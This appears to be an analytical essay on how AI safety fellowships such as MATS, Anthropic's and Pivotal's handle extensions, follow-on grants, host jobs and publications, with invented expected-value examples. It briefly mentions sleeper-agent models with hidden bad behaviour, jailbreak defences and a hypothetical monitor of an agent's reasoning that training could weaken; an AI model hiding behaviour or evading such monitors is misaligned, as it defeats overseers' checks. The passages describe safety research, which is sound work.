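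Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a broader scheme for people at any career stage. Its *Career development and transition funding* covers degrees, unpaid internships, independent study and periods of exploration. The proposal and personal statement can each be up to 250 words. Coefficient Giving aims to answer within six weeks and may answer sooner on request. In May 2026, it began a period of several weeks in which it assessed applications jointly with BlueDot, so applying to both during that time may not have given a fellow two independent chances.

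*Funding*, a May 2026 directory of AI safety funders, describes Manifund as a platform where individuals direct their own pools of money to listed projects. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, has been one of these regrantors. On his Manifund profile, he disclosed his roles at MATS and elsewhere, and said he had funded one project only in part to leave room for other donors and reduce his conflict of interest. A regrantor who already knows a fellow's work can judge it with little paperwork, but a grant to a MATS fellow from the co-director of MATS would lack the independent check that outside funding once provided.

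MATS's autumn 2026 term, for example, ended on 4 December, so a fellow who applied on the Friday of week six would have done so on 6 November.

| Grant | Stated time to a decision | Answer due | Compared with the end of term |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | about 5 days | 11 November | about three weeks before |
| BlueDot, Career Transition Grants | about 2 weeks | 20 November | two weeks before |
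| Coefficient Giving | within 6 weeks | 18 December | two weeks after |
| Lightcone Commons, regular round | about 2 months after the deadline | 22 January | seven weeks after |
| Transformative AI Fund | none given | unknown | unknown |

These are targets and averages, and the LTFF's experience in 2023 suggests treating them with caution. Nationality or location can matter too. BlueDot can't send money to some countries, including India, China and Russia, and Habryka considers it almost impossible to pay people in India or Russia. Someone who joined a fellowship from India and has to return home afterwards may therefore be unable to get funding from two of the main sources.

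### What the terms reward

Some grants reward finishing a project. The LTFF gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn research they had already completed and posted online into academic papers, with help from outside writers. It also paid two researchers $14,880 each for a study they had already done. BlueDot's Rapid Grants suit finishing as well, because a few thousand dollars can pay for a paper's missing experiments but not for a new line of research. Recipients also need written approval before materially changing the agreed purpose.

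The LTFF's grants for MATS work are harder to classify. There are 15, made up of the 14 already described and one for which Zhang and colleagues give no length. Two of the grant descriptions mention producing a paper, five explicitly mention continuing or extending earlier work, and most of the rest give only a topic. A few of the grants were ambitious, such as the three-month grant to explain and control how values develop in machine learning systems. None was for founding an organisation. But applicants wrote most of these descriptions themselves, before they had spent the money, so the descriptions mainly show what fellows thought a grantmaker would pay for.

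A series of short grants could also support work on a large question. The LTFF funded Logan Smith for two years at $40,000 every six months, during which he and his collaborators helped develop sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable features inside a language model. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager, considered research on them by independent researchers and Anthropic among the most meaningful AI safety advances of 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft objected that Anthropic's work was much more valuable than the independent work, but even if so, the grants had kept Smith working on a substantial question.

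To renew a grant without a gap in funding, though, a fellow must apply before it ends. On a six-month grant, that means applying by the end of month five if the fellow expects a reply in 29 days, or by the end of month three if replies take three months. In the second case, the fellow has three months to produce something that will persuade a grantmaker. That is about as long as the fellowship itself, so the fellow has much the same reason to choose a small question.

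Judging by their terms, BlueDot's Career Transition Grants come closest to supporting a larger project. They can last long enough, and BlueDot expects plans to change. It also wants something valuable to come out even if the original path fails, which is easier to promise for a project with several useful intermediate results than for one that produces nothing useful unless it succeeds. But the grants aim to get recipients into the field, and anyone who finds a full-time job has to return the unspent money. A fellow who takes a job halfway through a long project would have to persuade the new employer to let it continue.

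Coefficient Giving's scheme also funds research mainly as a step in a career. One recipient, Bryce Cai, planned to spend three to six months on introductory AI safety projects. He then got an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, where he built tests of how well AI agents use biological design tools, and the internship became a job. Cai estimated that his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer without the grant. Coefficient Giving chose this story for its own website, so it isn't good evidence of how often such grants succeed, but the funder did let him abandon his original plan for a better one. For questions that take years to research, the scheme may be most useful because it funds PhDs, which BlueDot generally doesn't.

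Founders now have better funding options than they did. BlueDot's *Grants* page lists Seed Grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for the first six to twelve months of a new project or organisation. The LTFF made similar grants, including $98,000 in 2023 to start Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI. The Transformative AI Fund prioritises new organisations. EA Funds argues that AI safety has plenty of fellowships and courses to train people but too few organisations to employ them, and that uncertain fundraising pushes potential founders towards secure jobs or PhDs.

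A shortage of grantmakers would push funders in the same direction. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, describes tens of billions of dollars that depend on a tiny number of people who can vet projects and recruit founders. The LTFF's departing head disagreed that evaluators' hours were the main bottleneck and thought it more important to notice neglected ideas. But a grantmaker who is short of time can give away about four times as much by funding a new organisation that needs $150,000 instead of a fellow who needs $35,000, if the two take equally long to assess.

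More organisations could eventually help fellows who have large research questions, because a research job can last longer than several six-month grants. But a fellow who founds one has to hire and manage staff and raise money, which leaves less time for research. The emphasis on founding therefore helps least when a fellow has a promising result and wants to spend a year working alone on a harder version of the question, not running an organisation.

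## What happens when a host organisation takes the project on?

A fellow who would rather not live on grants or run an organisation can continue the project at an existing one, usually the mentor's employer. Some fellows found their own organisation to host their project. The table shows typical arrangements, though a contract can change any of them.

| Form | Who pays | Who decides the question | Who can use the code, data and models afterwards |
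|---|---|---|---|
| Job | The employer | The employer, with some say for the researcher | The employer normally owns the work, and access to its private models ends with the job |
| Contract or visiting post | The host or an outside funder | The host and the researcher, by agreement | Depends on the contract |
| Renewed fellowship | The programme | The fellow and the mentor | Often the fellow, except for the mentor's private tools |
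| Unpaid work beside a new job | Nobody | The fellow and the former mentor, if the new employer allows it | The fellow can use whatever the old host has released or agreed to share |
| New organisation | Donors, investors or customers | The founders, while their funders agree | The organisation, which may need permission to use anything built at the old host |

In Britain and the United States, an employer normally owns the copyright in what employees write as part of their job. Contractors normally keep the copyright in their work unless the contract assigns it to the client, as many contracts do.

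### Jobs

The Anthropic Fellows Program has the best-documented route from a fellowship to a job. Anthropic planned it as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. It now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time. In a recruitment notice for cohorts from July 2026, Anthropic said over 40% had received an offer, while Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives a range of 25 to 50%. These figures are compatible because cohorts differ and some people turn offers down.

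Much of this success probably comes from who gets in. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) cites an acceptance rate of about 1.6% on more than 2,000 applications. Anthropic also looks for applicants who would be interested in working there full-time, so the fellowship also serves as a long job interview.

A host that offers a fellow a job may not take on the fellow's project. Anthropic describes its staff as "a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts", and says it values this over work on smaller puzzles. Most four-month projects are of the smaller kind. But Anthropic's mentors pitch the project ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape them with the mentor. A project that began as the host's idea is more likely to fit the host's plans than one the fellow proposed.

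A host can also adopt a project without keeping the fellow. One fellow developed a method that can block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules) after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic says the method became a key component of the safeguards on its released models. The company could have used it whether or not the fellow stayed.

Anthropic's fellows work mainly with openly available models and public interfaces. OpenAI's fellows get credits for its public interface but only restricted access to its internal systems, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline*. A fellow who leaves can therefore rerun most of the experiments elsewhere, but has to replace the compute budget, which is about $15,000 a month at Anthropic.

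An employee, by contrast, may gain better access but lose control over the work. Suppose an AI company hired the hypothetical fellow whose monitor reads an agent's written reasoning. The fellow might then be able to test the monitor on unreleased agents and records of their real work, which would answer the question far better than 200 programming tasks. But the company could decide that the results were too sensitive to publish. If the fellow later left, they would have to go back to the version they had built on public models.

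### Temporary posts and renewed fellowships

Anthropic mentions a "possible extension" to the four-month fellowship in its recruitment notice but doesn't give the terms. At the fellowship's usual rates, each extra month would cost about $31,700 in stipend and compute, twice the maximum for a MATS extension. Anthropic sponsors visas for many employees but can't for fellows, so a foreign fellow's existing work permit would have to cover the extension.

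Pivotal's extension includes funding, mentorship and workspace. Pivotal accepted about 90% of extension applications in the cohort before its summer 2026 term. In an earlier cohort it accepted 70%, according to Harvard Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow*. Both figures are shares of applicants, so the share of each whole cohort that continued was lower unless every fellow applied.

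Pivotal also has a clear rule that fellows own their research. Since its mentors work for other organisations and Pivotal pays for the extension, a fellow can keep working with the same mentor on the same question without joining the mentor's employer. But owning the research doesn't give a fellow any right to the mentor's private tools, so it's worth settling early what the project will depend on.

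According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, the ten-week programme in Cambridge offers its "top fellows" funded full-time posts of six months or more to continue their research. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes fellows' research directions as ambitious and lasting long beyond the programme. It supports this with testimonials from twelve of more than 200 fellows, which can show that some projects last but not how many.

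The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies AI policy, has a one-year visiting post above its short fellowships. GovAI's *Research Scholar* promises freedom to pursue many different projects, from policy or technical research to advising governments. Each scholar has a mentor, a research manager and a supervisor, who typically meets them weekly. Past scholars have spent time on secondment to governments, and one group of projects helped to define the field of technical AI governance. A former fellow could use the year to expand a fellowship project, but GovAI designed the post to develop careers, and someone with this much freedom may well choose a new question. The fellow would also have to compete with outsiders, because GovAI advertises the post openly.

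PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence or PrincInt, went furthest towards giving researchers long-term positions. It brings people from the natural and social sciences into AI safety, and in January 2024 it launched an affiliate programme for researchers with their own agendas. PIBBSS offered affiliates $5,000 a month for six months, followed by a review that could extend the term to twelve months. Permanent posts were a later possibility. Affiliates had to write a quarterly report and attend retreats, and they typically had a call with PIBBSS staff every two weeks. The programme was also open to people who had never been PIBBSS fellows.

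The PIBBSS affiliate programme stayed small. When PIBBSS later appealed for donations, it had six affiliates, compared with about 50 people who had done its three-month fellowship. It estimated that one affiliate would cost $50,000 for six months, or about $8,300 a month, compared with about $10,000 a month for an additional fellow. Yet it planned to spend any extra money on more fellows before more affiliates. PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* now lists a higher stipend of $6,000 to $10,000 a month, but PrincInt is not actively enrolling anyone.

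Universities can be hosts too. After its 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS reported that several of its twelve fellows had found ways to continue through academic posts or research organisations, but concluded that fellows needed more structured support afterwards. One of the twelve, Yevgeny Liokumovich, was already an assistant professor of mathematics in Toronto and planned to direct his students towards the topic. Unlike a typical fellow, he had a salary, potential collaborators and the authority to choose his question.

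A PhD offers years of funding, but the student has less control because the supervisor has to want the project. In a 2024 MATS survey of 72 former fellows, one had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into their thesis project. Another said that leaving to do work unrelated to their PhD had slightly harmed their relationship with their supervisor.

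### Working on without pay

LASR Labs advertises no funded extension, but reports that 90% of its former participants have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Those who keep working with their supervisors alongside a new full-time job probably do so on evenings and weekends. LASR participants write their papers in teams, so anyone who wants to build on a paper also has to agree with their co-authors on who can use the code and who gets credit, even if those co-authors have moved on.

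A fellow who works unpaid has independence, since nobody is paying for a particular result, but has very little time. An earlier estimate put a ten-week term at about 280 hours of experiments, which would take more than a year at five hours a week. Five hours a week may be enough to run a missing comparison or answer a reviewer, but it is hardly enough to start a larger study in a field where the models change every few months.

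The relationship with a mentor can last longer than the project. One former fellow told MATS that they had been discussing research constantly with their mentor for almost two years. Another was a postdoc in an unrelated subject and still thought about alignment in their spare time. Neither said in their comments whether the original project was still going.

### Founding an organisation

Founders have the most control over the research question, as long as they can raise money. One fellow from MATS's spring 2024 extension co-founded Decode Research. Adam Shai, a PIBBSS affiliate, founded Simplex and helped establish computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction, as an approach to AI safety. A former MATS fellow told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without the programme.

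Fellows rarely go on to found an organisation. Pivotal counts "a handful" of founders among 129 former fellows. Some programmes now help people to try, including the MATS Residency, which Larkin describes as having a track for researchers who may go on to launch an organisation. A founder can build on anything the old host has published, but may need a licence to use unpublished work. The new organisation can also outgrow the project that inspired it, or have little to do with the founder's fellowship research from the start.

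### Where MATS fellows were five months later

MATS followed up with the 36 fellows in its spring 2024 extension about five months after they finished, and 18 replied. The headcounts below are calculated from the percentages MATS reported.

| Situation in December 2024 | Share of replies | People |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
| No work | 17% | 3 |
| Job at an existing organisation | 6% or about 17% | 1 or 3 |
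| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |
| Co-founded an organisation | 6% | 1 |

MATS gives a figure of 6% for jobs at "technical safety orgs" in its summary, but later gives about 17% for jobs at "established orgs". The table adds up to 18 people with the second figure but falls two short with the first. MATS doesn't explain the difference, though the lower figure may leave out two people whose organisations did other kinds of work.

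Only 18 of the 36 fellows replied, so the percentages are rough. The true share without work could be as low as 8%, if everyone who didn't reply had work, or as high as 58%, if none of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people whose careers are going badly may be less inclined to reply.

Few fellows got the host they wanted. Near the end of the extension, 16 fellows told MATS their plans, and almost all gave joining an existing safety organisation as their first or second choice. MATS later identified one who had clearly succeeded. It found no clear case of a fellow who planned to join a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced models) and did so, although one took a technical job outside safety at such a lab. Several fellows were doing independent research while they looked for a permanent position, so the largest group in the table includes people waiting for a host.

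These results are also from 2024, before the Anthropic Fellows Program existed, and fellows may have better prospects now. But comparing MATS's one to three jobs out of 18 with Anthropic's 35% is misleading, because Anthropic selects fellows partly as potential employees and can hire them itself.

A better employment rate would not necessarily mean that more projects survived. A fellow who gets a job at a leading lab counts as a success even if they drop their project, and a fellow without a job may be spending every day finishing their paper. MATS counts both entering and continuing a PhD, so the four PhD students could be writing theses on their MATS projects or have gone back to topics they chose years earlier. To find out whether a project survived, MATS would have to ask whether anyone, including the mentor or a later fellow, was still working on the question.

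### When the host changes the question

A host is most useful when a project needs things a lone researcher can't buy. A grant can pay for compute, but not for daily conversations with people who know the problem, or for access to unreleased models. A researcher with an open-ended job also doesn't have to show results every few months to renew a grant. If the monitor project grew into a study of how training changes an agent's written reasoning, one person with a six-month grant would struggle, while a team inside an AI company might manage it easily.

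The drawback is that the host decides what the team works on. It may shelve the monitor because a product launch is close, or because a colleague has a better idea. If a fellow chose a small question to fit a short term, a more experienced team may be right to replace it, and the fellow may end up working on a far more ambitious one. But the host still chooses the question, and a fellow whose unusual question was the better one has little power to keep it.

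How much this matters depends on whose idea the project was. If the mentor proposed it as part of the host's research, a job there is probably the best way to keep it going. A fellow who proposed the project independently has more reason to prefer a post like those at Pivotal or GovAI, despite the shorter term, or to ask a prospective employer for a fixed share of working time and permission to publish. Releasing the code and data before the fellowship ends also helps, because the fellow can return to the project later and other people can continue it if the host loses interest.

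## When can extra time change what a fellow attempts?

Extensions, follow-on grants and jobs with a host all come after fellows have chosen a project, which is the main reason to doubt that extra time leads them to take on larger questions. A fellow who picks a project in week one and hears about the extra months near the end of the term can't count on them when choosing.

In the autumn of 2026, for example, MATS assigned projects in the Anthropic stream from 5 October, the start of week two, and the extension was due to begin around 18 December, ten and a half weeks later. The Research Plan comes between those dates, but a fellow who switches to a larger question at that point loses about a month of a ten-week term.

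One objection is that fellows can anticipate the extension. MATS accepts about four in five applicants for its extension, so a new fellow could plan for nine months of work from the first day. Fellows also rarely choose a project alone. Rocket and colleagues found that mentors most often shaped the choice, and some assigned the topic. A mentor who has seen several cohorts stay on can propose a project that needs the extra time. First-time mentors may be worse at judging how much time a project needs. Far fewer mentors than expected felt that the winter 2023-24 term had advanced their own research agenda, and Rocket and colleagues attributed this mainly to new mentors hoping for more than ten weeks allowed.

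The timing argument therefore depends on how much uncertainty is left, and whether it is enough to make the smaller project the better bet.

### A small project against a large one

All the numbers in this example are invented. A fellow in a ten-week term can choose a small project that fits into the term and has a 0.8 chance of success, which is worth 1. The fellow also has a 0.85 chance of getting a six-month extension and using it to improve the result, which adds 0.5 on average. The expected value of the small project is 0.8 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 1.225.

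The large project needs 36 weeks, which is the ten-week main term plus a six-month (26-week) extension. It has no results to show at week ten, and without an extension it is worth nothing. With an extension, it has a 0.4 chance of success, and success is worth 5. Its expected value is therefore 2 (0.4 × 5) multiplied by the chance of getting the extension. The small project has an expected value of 1.225, so the large project is worth more only if the chance of an extension is above 1.225 / 2, or about 0.61.

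If the programme promised the extra months to everyone, the large project would be clearly better, by 2 to 1.3. Without that promise, the better choice depends heavily on how likely the large project is to work.

| Chance that the large project succeeds, given enough time | Value if the extension is certain | Chance of an extension needed to beat the small project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.49 |
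| 0.4 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 1 | none is high enough |

A newcomer can't estimate a year-long project's chance of success to within 0.1, and a drop in that chance from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the threshold from 0.61 to 0.82, so a cautious fellow would take the small project.

Other assumptions make the large project more attractive. If an abandoned attempt leaves behind code or notes worth 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.54. Follow-on grants also help, because they can provide the same extra time as an extension. Suppose a fellow with a large project has a 0.5 chance of an extension and, if that fails, a 0.3 chance of a grant that pays for the same six months. The chance of being able to continue is then 0.65. The possibility of a grant also benefits the small project, which raises the threshold slightly, to 0.62, but the large project is now a slightly better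 choice.

### Why the average acceptance rate misleads

The relevant figure is the chance of an extension for a fellow with nothing to show at week ten, which may be much lower than the average for all applicants.

Suppose 100 fellows apply, 90 who already have a result and 10 who are partway through a large project. The programme accepts 80 of the 90 and 5 of the 10, so it announces an acceptance rate of 85%. A fellow who relies on this rate values the large project at 1.7 and chooses it. But the rate for unfinished projects is only 50%, which makes the large project worth 1, so the fellow should have chosen the small one.

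MATS publishes only an average, so fellows have to guess the rest from its criteria. Some of these allow for unfinished work. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) instructed reviewers to check whether the proposed work was achievable within the programme, "including extension phase, if appropriate", so a plan could run past week ten without losing points for that alone. It also assigned 60 of the 100 points to the threat model and the theory of change, where a fellow with an important question has plenty to write about. Almost everyone in the spring 2024 extension had felt far from publishable results when the main term ended, so MATS does accept unfinished projects, though most of those fellows presumably had some early results.

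MATS's blind review may now cover results as well as plans. For summer 2025, MATS described a blind review of the plan alone. In January 2026, it described a blind review of the term's "milestones", the second of which is the poster. If the wording is exact, the change would hurt a fellow who has no results to put on a poster. A good plan score offers little reassurance, since MATS found almost no relationship between plan scores and mentors' ratings in its latest cohort.

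The mentor can remove much of this uncertainty. In 2024, MATS told fellows that their mentor's assessment was still the main criterion for the extension. A mentor who proposes a large project knows why there may be no results by week ten, and could promise in week one to endorse the fellow as long as the work is careful. Economists who study research funding call this tolerance for early failure. The fellow has to hear the promise before choosing a project and has to believe it.

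The odds affect who stays in the field even if no fellow changes plans because of them. *The Field of AI Alignment* imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who both enter MATS or get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Bob works on something easier. The essay argues that selection favours people who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things. Of the 100 invented applicants, 10% had large projects, compared with only 6% of those accepted. If grantmakers and employers select the same way later, very few people will be left working on hard problems.

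The essay concedes that the easy things may be the right ones. Some large projects are hopeless, and a fellow is better off leaving those early, but at week ten the fellow may not be able to tell a hopeless project from a slow one.

### Small first, then large

A fellow can also do both projects, finishing the small one in the main term and starting the large one in the extension. A six-month extension is too short for this, because it has only 26 weeks and the large project needs 36. With a 12-month extension, again granted with probability 0.85, the plan is worth 0.8 + 0.85 × 2 = 2.5. That is better than starting the large project in week one, even if a six-month extension were guaranteed.

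Some of this advantage comes from having 62 weeks instead of 36. A fair comparison would also give 12 months to a fellow who starts with the large project and does the small one afterwards. That order is worth 2.8 multiplied by the chance of an extension, so the chance would have to be above 0.89 to beat 2.5. If the extension is certain, both orders are worth 2.8. Doing the small project first protects the fellow against being turned down, since that project is worth 0.8 even without an extension.

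The main uncertainty is the length of the extension. MATS offers six or 12 months but doesn't give the odds of each, and it said the 75 fellows who stayed after summer 2025 were continuing for six. A fellow who hopes for 12 months but gets six can still improve the small result instead. If the chance of getting 12 months is only 0.25, and the chance of getting any extension is still 0.85, the plan is worth 1.6. That is still better than planning only to improve the small project, but the fellow would probably never start the large one.

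One MATS stream already works roughly in this order. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda told applicants for early 2026 that pairs of fellows would spend 12 weeks on a paper, and that many would then take an extension of three to 12 months "to finish their paper and sometimes publish a second". The first paper has priority, and the second may be no larger than the first.

A mentor's views can also limit what a fellow attempts. Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, and he is fairly pessimistic about reverse-engineering a model completely. Fellows in his stream are therefore unlikely to attempt that, however many months they have.

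### What keeps fellows on the first paper

Doing the small project first works only if the fellow stops in time to do the large one. The large project takes 36 weeks, so a 52-week extension leaves 16 weeks to finish the first paper. If the paper takes longer, which several pressures make likely, the large project no longer fits.

Reviewers and the programme need some way to see that a fellow is making progress. MATS's 2024 rubric gave 40 points for planned activities and outputs, and fellows scored higher if these were specific, measurable and tied to dates, and if they explained how the timeline would change when something failed. A fellow with a half-written paper can easily list the missing experiments and the submission date, but one starting on a new question may not know yet what the experiments are. The instructions also warned that fellows whose projects changed significantly during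 the extension might need to contact the Long-Term Future Fund for advice. That obstacle has gone now that MATS pays, but MATS still holds extension fellows accountable for their progress.

Mentors also withdraw when fellows have to choose a new question. That choice takes judgement newcomers lack, whereas finishing a paper mostly takes work they already know how to do. Nanda describes his main role as lending fellows this judgement, by helping them choose a good problem, recognise a dead end and decide which of several directions to pursue. These skills take a long time to learn because feedback is slow, but a mentor can apply them quickly. By that account, a mentor with only a few hours to give during the extension should spend them helping the fellow choose the next project rather than commenting each week on the first paper.

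#### Looking for a job

Fellows need something to show employers well before the extension ends. Suppose a fellow with a six-month extension starts applying for jobs three months before the funding ends. If they began the large project in week one, they are in week 23 of 36 and have no result to put in an application, while a fellow who chose the small project may have had a paper for months.

In spring 2024, most of the 16 extension fellows who answered MATS's final survey worried that they weren't ready for technical jobs. They mentioned leading labs that wanted three to five years of engineering experience, and said they needed research experience to be credible. Their median confidence in their career plans was 6.5 out of 10. Former fellows told their successors that publications and a good reputation would help with later opportunities, and advised them to line up concrete options before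 the extension ended.

Career worries probably also affect the first choice of project. The number of fellows who saw their publication record as an obstacle rose during the summer 2023 term but fell during the following winter's term. Rocket and colleagues thought the winter fellows had deliberately chosen publishable projects instead of changing direction repeatedly or doing work they couldn't publish. This evidence is indirect, though it matched what the staff had seen. Choosing publishable projects was good for the fellows' careers, but some of the changes of direction they avoided might have led to better questions.

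If fellows care mainly about their careers, even a guaranteed extension may not be enough to make them attempt a large project. The large project in the example is worth 5 to the world, but an employer may see one strong paper and count it as two ordinary ones. The fellow's expected reward is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, no more than the small project offers in the main term alone. Even with the extra months guaranteed, the large project would make sense for the fellow's career only if a large success counted for more than three small ones.

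#### Conference deadlines

Fellows in the spring 2024 extension had about seven weeks before the NeurIPS deadline of 22 May. According to NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2024), abstracts were due a week earlier, so fellows had just over six weeks to decide what their paper would claim. The organisers warned that they might remove submissions with placeholder abstracts, which made it risky to submit a placeholder and choose a research question later. NeurIPS announced decisions on 25 September, two months after the extension ended on 25 July.

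A fellow could have ignored the conference deadline, but MATS encouraged publication, and some fellows suggested matching even the scope of projects to conference deadlines. If every fellow did this, conference deadlines would limit projects as the end of term had, which is the problem the extension was meant to solve.

How much a deadline matters depends on the cohort. If NeurIPS keeps a similar submission deadline in 2027, fellows who start an extension around 18 December will have about 22 weeks before it, enough for a fairly substantial new study. Fellows in the next cohort finish their main term on 10 April. If their extension starts two weeks later, they will have four weeks before the deadline, only enough to finish their existing work.

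Conferences can penalize small papers as well as reward them. NeurIPS discourages authors from splitting their results into too many papers, and may reject two overlapping papers if publishing one would make the other too incremental. A fellow who spends a year producing minor variations on the first result therefore also risks rejection.

### When a small result tests a large question

Finishing a small project can also be the best way to begin a large one. If the small project's result shows whether the larger idea can work, the fellow doesn't have to choose between the two projects.

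In *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez describes doing this on a much shorter timescale. He often spends a day on quick experiments, writes up the results and motivation, and asks colleagues for comments before deciding whether to continue. When he wanted to train language models on written feedback, he first spent a day or two checking whether a model could learn from such feedback in its prompt. The results were promising, which gave him a reason to develop a training method based on the idea. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) argues more generally for ordering tasks by how much information they give per unit of time, so that a researcher finds out early whether a project is feasible.

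In the invented example, suppose the small project gives a clear answer 80% of the time, and half of those answers are favourable. Suppose also that the large project works in exactly those favourable cases, so its overall chance of success is still 0.4. The ten weeks of the main term now count towards the 36, so a six-month extension is long enough. The fellow continues with the large project after a favourable answer, and otherwise uses the extension to improve the small result. The value of this approach is 0.8 + 0.85 × (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 2.76.

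This is slightly better than doing two unrelated projects, and it takes half the extension. Most of the gain comes from work that is useful to both projects. The information itself adds about 0.26, because the fellow avoids spending six months on a large project that would have failed.

The hypothetical monitor project from earlier could have worked this way. The fellow needs to know whether reading the agent's reasoning helps at all before testing whether the monitor still works on an agent trained with a penalty for setting off the alarm. The fellow left the comparison with a code-only monitor until after the main term, although it might have taken only a few days once the agent had completed its tasks. If the code-only monitor does almost as well, reading the reasoning adds little that the training could take away, and the fellow should look for harder tasks or a different question. Running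 the comparison in week four would have left six weeks to act on the answer.

This only works if the fellow chooses the small project to learn whether the large one will succeed. Fellows who want a safe paper tend to choose experiments whose outcome they can already guess, so they learn little about the large project. Fellows also need help choosing the small project. Perez thinks his habit of following promising results works less well for junior researchers unless a mentor gives them a direction or checks that the one they have makes sense.

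He also says that quick experiments help less when the uncertainty is conceptual. Before the work on "sleeper agents" (models with hidden bad behaviour that safety training failed to remove), his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about which kind of failure would be worth demonstrating, a question no quick experiment could have settled. The MATS team that looked for exact definitions of intuitive concepts had a similar difficulty. They could have tried a method on roundness within a few weeks, but even if it had succeeded, they would have learned little about whether it would work for agency.

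## What do surveys and publication counts show?

If fellows respond to these pressures, most of them will spend an extension finishing their first paper. Nearly all the public evidence on whether they do comes from MATS, which has surveyed its former fellows several times and tracks what they publish. Fellows who stay for an extension are clearly more likely to produce a paper. It is much harder to tell whether the extra months caused this, or whether anyone used them to take on a larger question.

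### How fellows described spring 2024

MATS surveyed the 36 fellows in the spring 2024 extension twice and got 16 replies the first time and 18 the second. Some fellows presumably answered both surveys, so the two together may cover little more than half the group.

The fellows had stayed to continue research they had barely begun, and they described the extension as the time to finish experiments and write papers. MATS calls this a move from exploration to execution. Many fellows added that the extension is often the only time in the fellowship when people produce work that outsiders can read and judge.

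This mostly describes finishing work, but a few comments suggest something more. Sara Price valued the freedom to explore, and a fellow called Roman credited his research manager with helping him get from "stupid/crackpot ideas" to deeper understanding and solid results. But an idea can mature without the question behind it getting larger, and MATS doesn't report how many fellows enlarged or replaced their question.

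A third of fellows felt that their output fell below their initial goals, a third that it met them and a third that it exceeded them. If the question was part of the second survey, each third is six people. These answers are hard to interpret without knowing the goals. A fellow who hoped to submit one paper and submitted two would have exceeded their goals, while a fellow who hoped to settle a hard question and got halfway would have fallen short, even if the second fellow did more valuable research.

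About 75% of the fellows published their research in some form, whether as a conference paper, a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review), a blog post or a collection of code. MATS's report is inconsistent about how many fellows had peer-reviewed work. MATS writes in the summary that a conference accepted work from 57% of the fellows *who had published*, but later writes that 57% of the *total cohort* published a peer-reviewed paper. If the summary is right, only about 43% of all fellows had a peer-reviewed paper.

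The summary fits the arithmetic better. Eight out of 14 rounds to 57%, while no whole number of people out of 36, 18 or 16 does. If those 14 were among the 18 fellows in the second survey, they would make up 78% of them, which is close to "around 75%". Eight of the 18 (44%) would then have had a peer-reviewed paper by December 2024.

The timing of the count also favours small projects. A fellow who put the first paper aside in June 2024 and started on a larger question would have had six months to answer it, write it up and get it through peer review before MATS counted publications.

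### Papers by fellows who left and fellows who stayed

A larger comparison comes from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of the same unsigned set of May 2026 analyses as the study of plan scores. It uses MATS's record of former fellows' papers and citations, and assigns each fellow to the latest cohort they attended. Fellows whose latest cohort was an extension had stayed on, while the others left after the main term, either by choice or because MATS turned them down for the extension.

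| Main term | Left: at least one paper | Stayed: at least one paper | Median papers, left and stayed | Mean citations, left and stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 1 and 1 | 41.7 and 45.9 |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 1 and 3 | 33.0 and 37.8 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 2 and 2 | 10.3 and 18.9 |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 0 and 1 | 0.9 and 8.3 |
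| All four | 69 of 116 (59%) | 134 of 179 (75%) | | |

In every row, a larger share of the fellows who stayed had a paper. The overall gap is about 15 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 26. This slightly understates the difference, because the fellows who stayed include many more people from summer 2025, who have had the least time to publish. The average of the four separate gaps is 20 points.

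Of the 87 fellows in the winter 2026 term, 12 (14%) had a paper by May 2026, about six weeks after their main term ended. The summer 2025 term held its closing symposium on 22 August, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, and almost half of the fellows who left then had a paper less than nine months later. So fellows publish most of their papers after the main term, and many do so without an extension.

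The publication gap between fellows who stayed and those who left hasn't closed over time, as it should if extensions simply brought forward papers that would have appeared anyway. In the two oldest cohorts combined, 59% of those who left had a paper after about two years, compared with 86% of those who stayed, a gap of 27 points. In the two newer cohorts, the gap is only 9 points. Chance could explain the difference between the older and newer cohorts, but the figures fit poorly with the idea that the fellows who left eventually catch up. Some of those who left with a half-written paper probably never went back to it.

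MATS lists returning fellows only under their latest cohort, which makes the older rows harder to interpret. The spring 2024 extension had 36 fellows, but only 25 appear under it, and many of the other 11 are probably in later rows. If the most successful fellows were the most likely to get a second extension, the rule would make the spring 2024 group look weaker than it was and a later group look stronger. This may be one reason 94% of the fellows who stayed after summer 2024 had a paper.

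#### Citations

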